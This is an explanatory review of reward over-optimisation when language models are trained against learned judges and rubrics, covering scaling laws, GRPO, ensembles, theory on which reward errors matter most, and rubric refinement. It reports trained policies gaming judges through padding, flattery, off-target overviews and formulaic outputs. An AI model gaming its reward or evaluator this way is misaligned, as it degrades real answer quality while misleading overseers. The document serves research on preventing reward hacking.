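# Reward over-optimisation against learned judges, and iterative rubric refinement as a way to limit it

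## Training a language model against a judge, and how over-optimisation is measured

A large language model first learns to continue text, and later training shapes how it answers people. In much of this later training, the model writes answers, an automatic scorer grades them, and an algorithm changes the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks, the scorer can be a simple program that runs the code or checks the final number in a calculation. No such program can grade medical advice, a short story or a summary, so the scorer for these tasks is usually a second language model, which makes mistakes.

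Reward over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the model's scores keep rising because of the judge's mistakes while its answers get worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. "Reward hacking" is the wider term for any behaviour that raises the score without improving quality. From 2025 on, many researchers hoped to limit the problem by giving the judge a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and some repeatedly revised the rubric based on what the model wrote.

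### The loop and its scorer

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In each round, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, the scorer gives every response a number, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. The updated policy then answers the next batch. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a fairly typical setup, with about 20,000 medical prompts, 16 responses to each, a policy with 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model as the scorer.

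Training maximises the proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for quality. To check whether the policy is really improving, researchers need a gold score, the best estimate of true quality they can get, which they never use for training.

For years the usual scorer was a reward model. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns from many thousands of such picks to give any single response a score r. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in score into a probability:

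P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If A scores one point higher, it has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and if it scores two points higher, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The score also does not record why people preferred a response.

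A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, with instructions to grade a response or choose between two. It needs no special training for this. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* notes that judges tend to favour longer responses, responses in a particular position in the prompt, and responses they wrote themselves, and that they grade badly on problems they could not have solved. A person reading a judge's verdicts can allow for these flaws, but a policy trained on them will drift towards whatever the judge overrates.

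### What a rubric is, with an example

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model an expert-quality answer to each prompt and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) worked from human-written rubrics, which averaged about 10 criteria for everyday prompts and 18 for science problems.

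The reward is a weighted average. Write w for a criterion's weight, and g for the judge's mark, 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. In the version that Rezaei and colleagues use, a criterion may describe a fault and carry a negative weight:

reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Take an invented prompt, "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?", with three criteria:

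- +6: gives a time between 9 and 12 minutes
- +2: tells the reader to cool the egg in cold water
- −4: contains material that has nothing to do with the question

Response A reads: "Ten minutes, then straight into cold water." It meets both positive criteria and avoids the fault, so it scores (6 + 2)/8 = 1. Response B reads: "Ten minutes. Eggs have been a staple food since antiquity and feature in many festivals." It meets only the 6-point criterion and has the fault, so it scores (6 − 4)/8 = 0.25.

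The denominator leaves out the negative weight because including it would bring the total to 4 and give response A a score of 2, when the maximum should be 1. If the fault were weighted at −8, the total would be zero and the score would be undefined. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this problem by wording their "pitfall" criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that all weights are positive and the denominator is their sum.

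The egg rubric can fail in two ways. If the judge overlooks the festivals in response B, the response scores 6/8 = 0.75 instead of 0.25. This is a judge failure, because the criterion is sound but the marking is wrong, and a better judge would fix it. In practice, researchers detect such failures by using stronger judges. The second kind of failure occurs if a third response says, "Ten minutes in the microwave, then cold water." The egg would probably burst, yet the response earns full marks because no criterion mentions the method. This is a rubric gap, which a better judge would not fix because the rubric omits a quality that matters.

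### From scores to an update

Most of the rubric experiments turn scores into updates with an algorithm called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor PPO, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a separate network, often as large as the policy, to predict how good a response ought to be, and rewards the policy for beating the prediction. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with its siblings:

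advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much changing any word's probability in a single update can improve the training objective.

Suppose the policy writes four responses about the egg: A and B as above, C ("Ten minutes.", reward 0.75) and D ("Until it is done.", reward 0). The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.40, which gives advantages of +1.26 for A, −0.63 for B, +0.63 for C and −1.26 for D. Training therefore makes the policy less likely to write B, which mentions festivals. But if the judge makes a single mistake, overlooking the festivals and giving B 0.75, B's advantage becomes +0.33 and training makes the same response more likely.

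An error that raises the score of every response to a prompt equally does no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean score removes it. It also makes no difference whether a rubric handles a fault with a negative weight or a positively worded criterion, provided that the judge marks both wordings alike, because within one prompt the two scales differ only by a shift and a stretch, which the formula removes. If all responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt; the rubric is then said to be saturated. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that people tend to run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than older methods, since a response's advantage is measured entirely against the other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

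Throughout this literature, the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started from. For any response, we can divide the trained policy's probability of writing it by the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. For example, if the policy now writes only responses that made up one in a thousand of the starting model's, with their relative frequencies unchanged, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence, called the KL penalty, from what training maximises, so that moving further from the starting model helps only if the reward rises by more than the penalty. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the training objective.

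### Measuring over-optimisation in a simulation

Researchers had seen over-optimisation before 2022, but their evidence was mostly anecdotal. Measuring it systematically would have required human judgements at many points along many training runs, which would have been expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised the policy against a proxy and could measure the policy's gold score at any point with very little computation.

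They optimised against the proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n involves no training. The policy writes n responses, and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. The KL divergence for best-of-n is convenient to calculate because it depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

The paper's appendix includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for single questions are erratic (at n = 30,000 the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored fairly highly), but averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a smooth curve that rises,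 peaks and then falls as n increases.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these two curves describe the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α measures the early gains, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation later erodes them. Both are fitted to data. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that ran to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve is unreliable near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

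Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βe^(α/β − 1).

With invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples, with a gain of one unit of gold score. At d = 3, or about 22,000 samples, the gain falls to 0.75 even though the proxy score is higher. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples, the chosen responses are no better than the first sample. For reinforcement learning, with invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36. At 25 nats the gain is down to 0.98. Nats should not be compared between the two methods, because Gao and colleagues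 found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, picking high proxy scores would partly mean picking lucky noise. The gold score would then rise less than the proxy score, but a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the proxy's behaviour on unfamiliar text. For example, if longer answers were always better among the responses the proxy learned from, it may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps. Some errors therefore matter much more than others, especially errors about the high-reward tail, the small share of responses that are best by true quality.

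Larger reward models reduced the decline. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell steadily. In the example above, a small cut in β, from 0.5 to 0.4, raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves it from 7.4 nats to 20. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size hardly did better than guessing. A larger policy started higher, gained less and peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

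The simulation is limited because its gold model is itself a reward model, with the same kind of architecture as the proxies, so it does not capture any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

### What later scaling laws added

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate scorer. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains the policy straight on preference pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the starting model and the rejected one less likely. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. Their gold score was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary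 to the one in the dataset. Under all three methods, the win rate again rose and then fell as d increased. Some runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised most, and the largest hardly did so under IPO. The reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so these data are better evidence for the rise and fall than for any exact formula describing it.

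Judges that write their verdicts as text have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with such judges in creative writing. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories served as the gold judge. Judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained on its verdicts and then supplied preferences for a policy's fresh responses. Larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A judge's accuracy predicted the policy's quality less well than its size did. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings their policies peaked lower than policies trained with judges that answered at once. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold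 rating rose to 803 Elo points (the scale used for chess players) and then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy reached at the same step with an untrained judge.

That experiment also shows how much the results depend on the choice of gold judge. In one of the settings where the quick-answering judge did better, 94 per cent of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly. When Raychev and colleagues had a different large judge compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the supposedly better side 42 times, which is close to chance.

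The most recent revision of the scaling laws, from September 2026, concerns data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the gains depend on the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

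The smaller of K and log M limits the gain. While K is below log M, the gain grows as √K, which is the early climb that Gao and colleagues saw. Once K exceeds log M, the data contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation can only waste effort or do damage. The KL budget should therefore grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues proved this for an idealised problem, then tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, against 99.0 per cent for plain log M and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. The square root fitted clearly better than plain log M only with the larger proxies and noise-free labels. Fits were looser with noisy labels. The experiments used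 best-of-n and a reweighting of stored responses, so nobody has yet checked the rule on a policy that is being trained.

If the result holds, it is discouraging, because √log M grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent, and doubling it from a base of 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The proof assumes, however, that someone picks the pairs for comparison in advance, without knowing their quality. It does not cover data gathered in response to what the policy has begun to write, which is how the more promising remedies work.

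### The older remedies and what they cost

The KL penalty is the remedy that requires the least extra computation. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. The policy stopped sooner on the same curve, and at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, eliminated over-optimisation with a penalty alone, but it had to be 20 times as strong as the one that sufficed in combination with several reward models, and it made the policy noticeably worse.

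Their main proposal was to use several reward models. They trained five on the same data, with different random seeds, and scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A flawed response then has to score well with all five models. In best-of-n, the decline disappeared, and final gold scores were about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model, or 75 per cent higher when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. A plain average did not stop the decline with those noisy labels. Under PPO, the two conservative scoring methods also needed a small KL penalty. This approach requires training and running five models, although *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reached similar gold scores with one model that has three output layers.

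The benefit of an ensemble is also limited. If J scorers make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers. With ρ = 0.5, five scorers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. Afrin and Shihab (2026) build on this formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* and prove that the scores alone can never reveal an error that all the scorers share. If every scorer overrates flattery by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if flattery really improved the answers. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

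Fresh labels supply such evidence. Developers stop from time to time, have people compare the policy's current responses, and train a new reward model on the results. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. Split a distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and the gold score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k more than before. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four stages would move the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high. That is surely too good to be true. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances simply add up, and Gao and colleagues say themselves that it must fail once the stages get short enough. They did not test it. But the direction is plausible, because each new reward model learns from the very kind of text that the last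 one misjudged. *DeepSeekMath* used an automated variant, which kept training the reward model on the policy's latest outputs mixed with a tenth of older data.

Human labels are the main expense, and every round needs a new batch. Rubric refinement applies the same idea to a rubric, which is cheaper to update because a new criterion is just a line of text that the judge can apply immediately. During training, it adds, splits, rewrites or deletes criteria based on actual responses, whereas a static rubric stays fixed.

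## Theory: which errors in a reward do the most damage

Gao and colleagues' curves show that the gold score eventually falls, but not which of the reward's errors cause the fall. Anyone revising a rubric needs to know this, because nobody can fix every error. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that errors about the best responses matter most. On their account, failing to distinguish excellent responses from merely good ones eventually spoils training, while confusing mediocre responses with poor ones does little harm. Their argument rests on a short theorem about the policy that training would reach if it worked perfectly.

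### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let β be the strength of the KL penalty (it has nothing to do with the β in Gao and colleagues' curves). A simple formula then gives the best possible policy. For a response y with reward r(y),

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training in this ideal form reweights what the starting model could already write. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gains a factor of 148 over a response that scores 0.5. At β = 1/30, a weaker penalty, the factor is 3.3 million. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, uses the same formula to predict which failures optimisation will amplify.

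Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies this to a flawed reward. Let R be the true quality of a random response from the starting model, and let f be the map that turns true quality into the proxy reward, so that f(R) = R for a perfect proxy. Then

average true quality after training = E[R × e^(f(R)/β)] / E[e^(f(R)/β)]

where E means the average over the starting model's responses. The true quality of each response counts in proportion to a weight, and the weight depends only on the proxy reward.

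### The theorem

Zhang and colleagues assume that R is uniform between 0 and 1, which makes true quality a percentile. A response with quality 0.9 beats 90 per cent of the starting model's responses. Average quality equals the win rate against the starting model, and this win rate begins at 0.5. The assumption loses little generality, because percentiles preserve the order of any quality scale without ties.

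They also assume that the proxy rewards are uniform, so errors change which responses get each score but not how many do. This is a stronger assumption, because the gaps between proxy rewards determine the exponential weights. Real rubric scores are clustered, with many ties.

Theorem 1 has two parts. The KL divergence is

KL = ((1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1) / (e^(1/β) − 1) − ln β − ln(e^(1/β) − 1)

which does not contain f, and for small β is very close to ln(1/β) − 1. Now let u stand for a proxy reward and f⁻¹(u) for the true quality of the response that receives it. The second part is

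win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The proof substitutes R = f⁻¹(u) into Proposition 1. Since u = f(R) is uniform, both averages become integrals from 0 to 1, and the denominator equals β(e^(1/β) − 1). The KL divergence and the average proxy reward depend only on the distribution of proxy scores, which f does not change. A developer who watches only those two numbers during training would therefore see the same curves with a perfect proxy and a terrible one.

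Mistakes about the responses with the highest proxy rewards do the most damage because the weight e^(u/β) rises steeply with u. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses receive 63 per cent of the trained policy's probability. At β = 1/30 they receive 95 per cent, so mistakes about the other responses can affect only the remaining 5 per cent.

### The theorem in numbers

The table gives the win rate that the formula produces for a correct proxy and four faulty ones. Zhang and colleagues studied the kinds of reversal in the second, third and fourth rows, where the proxy ranks one block of responses backwards and the rest correctly. The last row adds an invented case in which the worst 1 per cent of responses receive the highest proxy rewards and all the others move down slightly.

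| Proxy | β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | β = 1/30 (2.4 nats) | β = 0.01 (3.6 nats) | Limit as β shrinks to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.967 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Top 10% reversed | 0.890 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.90 |
| Top 50% reversed | 0.595 | 0.533 | 0.510 | 0.50 |
| Bottom 90% reversed | 0.642 | 0.925 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Worst 1% ranked top | 0.815 | 0.717 | 0.368 | 0.01 |

If the proxy reverses the order of the top 10 per cent of responses, the win rate peaks at 0.925, near β = 0.037, then falls towards 0.90 as β approaches 0. This is because the response at the 90th percentile of true reward has the highest proxy reward, and a policy with almost no penalty almost always produces it. If the proxy reverses the top half, the win rate peaks at 0.63, near β = 0.22, then falls towards 0.5. In general, if the proxy reverses the top share c, the win rate tends to 1 − c as β approaches 0.

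How far the win rate falls depends on how many of the top-ranked responses are in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues write that the win rate "collapses" when the proxy is inaccurate in the high-reward region, but when that region is small, the win rate falls only two or three points from its peak. Reversing the order of the top responses can push the policy below the starting model only if the reversed block contains more than half of all responses.

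Tied scores do less harm than reversed rankings. If a rubric gives every response in the top tenth the same score, Proposition 1 implies that the policy ends up choosing among those responses in their original proportions, which gives a win rate of 0.95.

The fourth row supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that accuracy at the top matters most, but only once optimisation is fairly strong. A proxy that ranks only the top 10 per cent correctly, and the other 90 per cent backwards, is almost perfect at 3.6 nats, but at 1.3 nats it is far worse than the proxy with the reversed top. The two perform equally well at about 2.4 nats, which is also the KL divergence of best-of-n with 29 samples. For a lightly trained policy, getting the rest of the ranking wrong does more damage. In Zhang and colleagues' plots, the worst achievable win rate is already close to the best possible one if the proxy ranks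 the top 40 per cent correctly.

The most worrying result is in the last row, where only the worst 1 per cent of responses receive a badly wrong score, yet the policy falls below the starting model at about 3.2 nats. This happens because the exponential weight grows with a response's proxy reward, whatever its true quality. Zhang and colleagues' test cases avoid this problem because they only reorder responses within a block at one end of the scale, so the worst responses never reach the top unless the block covers nearly the whole scale. A rubric therefore has to separate excellent responses from good ones and also keep bad responses from scoring as well as either.

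### When equally good responses get different scores

The map f takes true quality as its only input, so it gives equally good responses the same proxy reward. But learned judges can score equally good responses differently, and policies exploit this, for example with padding and flattery.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part. The trained policy then contains an extra factor that depends on how the spurious part varies among responses of the same true quality. Suppose padding does not affect true quality, the judge adds 0.3 to the score of any padded response, and β = 0.1. Training then multiplies the probability of a padded response by about 20, relative to an equally good unpadded one.

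If a tenth of the responses at every quality level are padded, the bonus raises the padded share of the policy's output from 10 to 69 per cent. This uses up KL divergence but does not change the mix of good and poor responses. If instead 20 per cent of poor responses and 1 per cent of good ones are padded, the bonus multiplies the ratio of poor to good responses by about four. Whether rewarding an irrelevant feature lowers quality therefore depends on how often the feature occurs in poor responses compared with good ones.

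Theorem 1 also covers such cases if f⁻¹(u) is redefined as the average true quality of all responses with proxy reward u. The formula for the win rate still holds because the policy's weights depend only on u. With this change, the theorem no longer gives special importance to mistakes about the best responses. Under strong optimisation, the win rate depends on the average true quality of the responses the judge scores highest. That average falls when the judge gives a top score to a poor, padded response, just as it does when the judge ranks an excellent response too low.

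### Average error

Other theoretical work ties the damage to a single number for the whole reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the mean squared error ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the starting model's responses. They compare any method of choosing responses with some better policy, and define the coverage C as the average, over the better policy's responses, of how many times likelier it is to write them than the starting model. In the worst case, every method falls short of the better policy by at least

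¼ √(C × ε²)

For best-of-n, they proved that the shortfall can grow roughly as √(n × ε²), so drawing more samples eventually does harm.

Zhang and colleagues present their theorem as an advance on such "global statistics", and the table shows that average error is a poor guide to which of two rewards will train the better policy. Reversing the bottom 90 per cent gives a mean squared error of 0.243. Reversing the top 10 per cent gives 0.0003, about 700 times less, but produces the worse policy at 3.6 nats.

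But Huang and colleagues' bound describes the worst case for a given average error, which is also an error concentrated on rare responses with high proxy rewards. Ranking the worst 1 per cent of responses at the top gives a mean squared error, ε², of 0.0099. With n = 100, √(n × ε²) is then about 1, which is the whole range of the quality scale, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. A pool of 100 responses has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one of the bad 1 per cent, and if it does, best-of-n will choose one. A small average error therefore limits the damage only while optimisation is too weak to find the rare responses that the reward misjudges.

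Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, connect the two approaches. They let the error differ between equally good responses, and derive an exact expression for how much true reward a policy loses by training on the proxy. In effect, the proxy-trained policy is the policy that true rewards would have produced, with each response's probability multiplied by

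e^(error/β)

and then rescaled. This treats overrating and underrating very differently. If a judge underrates one excellent response, the policy can write another. If it overrates one bad response by enough, that response can take over the output. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reaches a compatible result. The limit on true improvement contains a deduction for overrating, which is close to the average overestimate when the KL penalty is strong and approaches the largest overestimate as the penalty weakens.

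Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that averaging many reward models brings the policy close to the one that true rewards would give, and that the gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. The proof requires the models' errors to average out to zero for every response, so it does not cover errors that all the models share.

The exponential weighting comes from the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. The weight then grows linearly instead of exponentially with the proxy reward above a cutoff. With a suitable penalty strength, their method matches the theoretical lower bound up to a constant factor, and drawing more samples never invalidates its guarantee. In their experiments with grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n got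 worse as n grew, while the new method levelled off.

### Rare but enormous errors

All the examples so far have rewards between 0 and 1, but many reward models have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a worse failure for these models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and examine how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. If it falls more slowly than any exponential curve, the error is heavy-tailed. Incomes and stock-market returns are roughly heavy-tailed, with rare values far larger than the rest.

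When the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high average proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily small. It can do this by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally writing a response with a huge error. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the chance of an error above a million to 1 in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. True quality hardly changes, because 99,999 responses in 100,000 are what the starting model would have written. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

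Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the policy fails to improve rather than doing active harm. The KL penalty does not prevent it, because the policy barely moves. They claim that such a policy exists and scores extremely well, but not that training must find it.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, even though there are large errors among the highest scores. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because the errors in a reversed block depend on quality. Within such a block, the lower-quality responses get the highest scores.

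The reassuring result requires the judge's errors to be independent of true quality. If they only average zero at every level of quality, the judge can still be useless as a training target. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a bell curve. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. Very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so strong optimisation brings no gain in quality.

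Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve, which suggests light tails. They then searched for text with an unusually high score. Producing the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out heavy tails. If the tails are light, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, and that text with a large positive error also tends to be worse.

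A rubric score has fixed limits, which rules out the catastrophic case. For a reward between 0 and 1, a standard inequality that Mroueh discusses limits the gain in average reward to √(KL/2), or about 0.012 at a KL of 0.0003 nats. This is an advantage over an unbounded reward model, but it does not prevent the damage in the table, where every reward lies between 0 and 1.

### What training reaches in practice

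The formulas above for a trained policy describe the best possible policy under a penalty, and actual training may fall well short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the greatest possible reward at each KL divergence for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, but PPO and GRPO stayed far below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

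Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study the path instead of the destination. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, which change the policy in small steps. In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' model, the log-weight of a response, which sets its probability, grows at the rate

(its current probability) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

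A mediocre response with a probability of 0.2 and a reward 0.1 above average gains probability at a rate of 0.02. An excellent response with a probability of 0.001 and a reward 0.6 above average gains it at a rate of 0.0006, more than thirty times slower. The policy therefore shifts towards common, mediocre responses first, and Shang and colleagues proved that it can stay stuck there for an arbitrarily long time.

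Some errors are harmless on this account. If a judge wrongly scores a response below the policy's initial average, the error usually does not matter unless the response is one of the best. Errors on responses that the starting model almost never writes usually do not matter either. Other errors help. A judge that marks down a common mediocre response keeps the policy from getting stuck on it, and true quality can rise faster than with perfect rewards.

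This limits Zhang and colleagues' conclusion early in training, when errors about very rare responses have little effect whether those responses are excellent or terrible. But an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one, because in Shang and colleagues' bound, the permitted initial probability of the misjudged responses shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Their proofs cover a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. The new accuracy measures they built from the theory usually predicted a trained policy's performance better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but their correlation with performance was sometimes still weak.

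### Where to find the best responses

If the top responses matter most, we need examples of them, and these are hard to find. A response in the top 1 per cent turns up about once in 100 samples, so finding a pair takes about 200 samples and a judge that can already recognise them. Preference data are limited in the same way. Aouad and colleagues base their upper limit partly on the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of those.

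Zhang and colleagues therefore take strong responses from other models, or produce them with long reasoning or rewriting. A reward model trained on these responses may learn superficial features of the stronger model's writing instead of what makes it good. When they added 5,000 such responses to 5,000 from the policy itself, the reward model was no better at guiding the policy. They note that other researchers have succeeded with up to 20 million examples, but few specialised fields have that much data.

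A rubric can make more efficient use of the same responses, because a criterion such as "recommends urgent imaging" applies to any model's writing and doesn't depend on its style. But two strong responses often meet all the same criteria and tie. Zhang and colleagues' refinement method adds criteria to break such ties.

The theorem does not quite justify using responses from a much stronger model to refine the criteria. Its quality scale consists of percentiles of the starting model's own output, and a response that the starting model would almost never write lies beyond the top of that scale. Criteria that separate two of the stronger model's responses help only if they also separate the best responses that the policy can produce, and that has to be tested by experiment.

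## Training comparisons: rubrics against single-score rewards

Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to any proxy reward, so it gives no reason to prefer a rubric to a reward model. The case for rubrics depends on what a judge can grade reliably and what a written criterion leaves out.

### The case for separate criteria

Checking whether a reply gives a cooking time is easier than judging how good the reply is. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues add in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) that a program can answer some narrow questions without a language model, for example by counting commas or looking for a keyword.

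*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry formula to argue informally that a judge detects a difference on one criterion more reliably when it judges that criterion alone. Suppose one response beats another by Δ on one criterion and ties on the rest. A judge who looks only at that criterion picks the better response with probability 1/(1 + e^−sΔ), where s measures how sharply the judge discriminates. A judge who gives one verdict on the whole rubric responds only to αΔ, where α is the criterion's share of overall quality. With invented values s = 2, Δ = 1 and α = 0.1, the probability of picking the better response is 88 per cent for the single-criterion judge and 55 per cent for the whole-rubric judge.

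When ten criteria are marked separately and the marks are added up, each criterion makes up only a tenth of the reward, but errors in the ten marks partly cancel. As with ensembles, errors cancel less when they are correlated. At an average correlation of 0.5, ten checks reduce error only about as much as 1.8 independent ones. A judge that favours fluent writing, for example, may well pass a fluent response on every criterion.

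The second argument is that a reward model learns whatever separates preferred responses from rejected ones, including stylistic features such as length and phrasing, while a criterion directs the judge to one relevant property. In an example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the prompt asks for a sentence containing "dense". Skywork, a highly ranked open reward model, scored two acceptable sentences at 33.1 and 8.0, while a judge with a checklist scored them at 97.3 and 96.6.

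People can also read a rubric and fix it. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that training on checklists sometimes led models to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. They added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly and without off-topic material. This is quicker than collecting new preference labels, but the problem they fixed also shows that a policy can exploit an explicit checklist.

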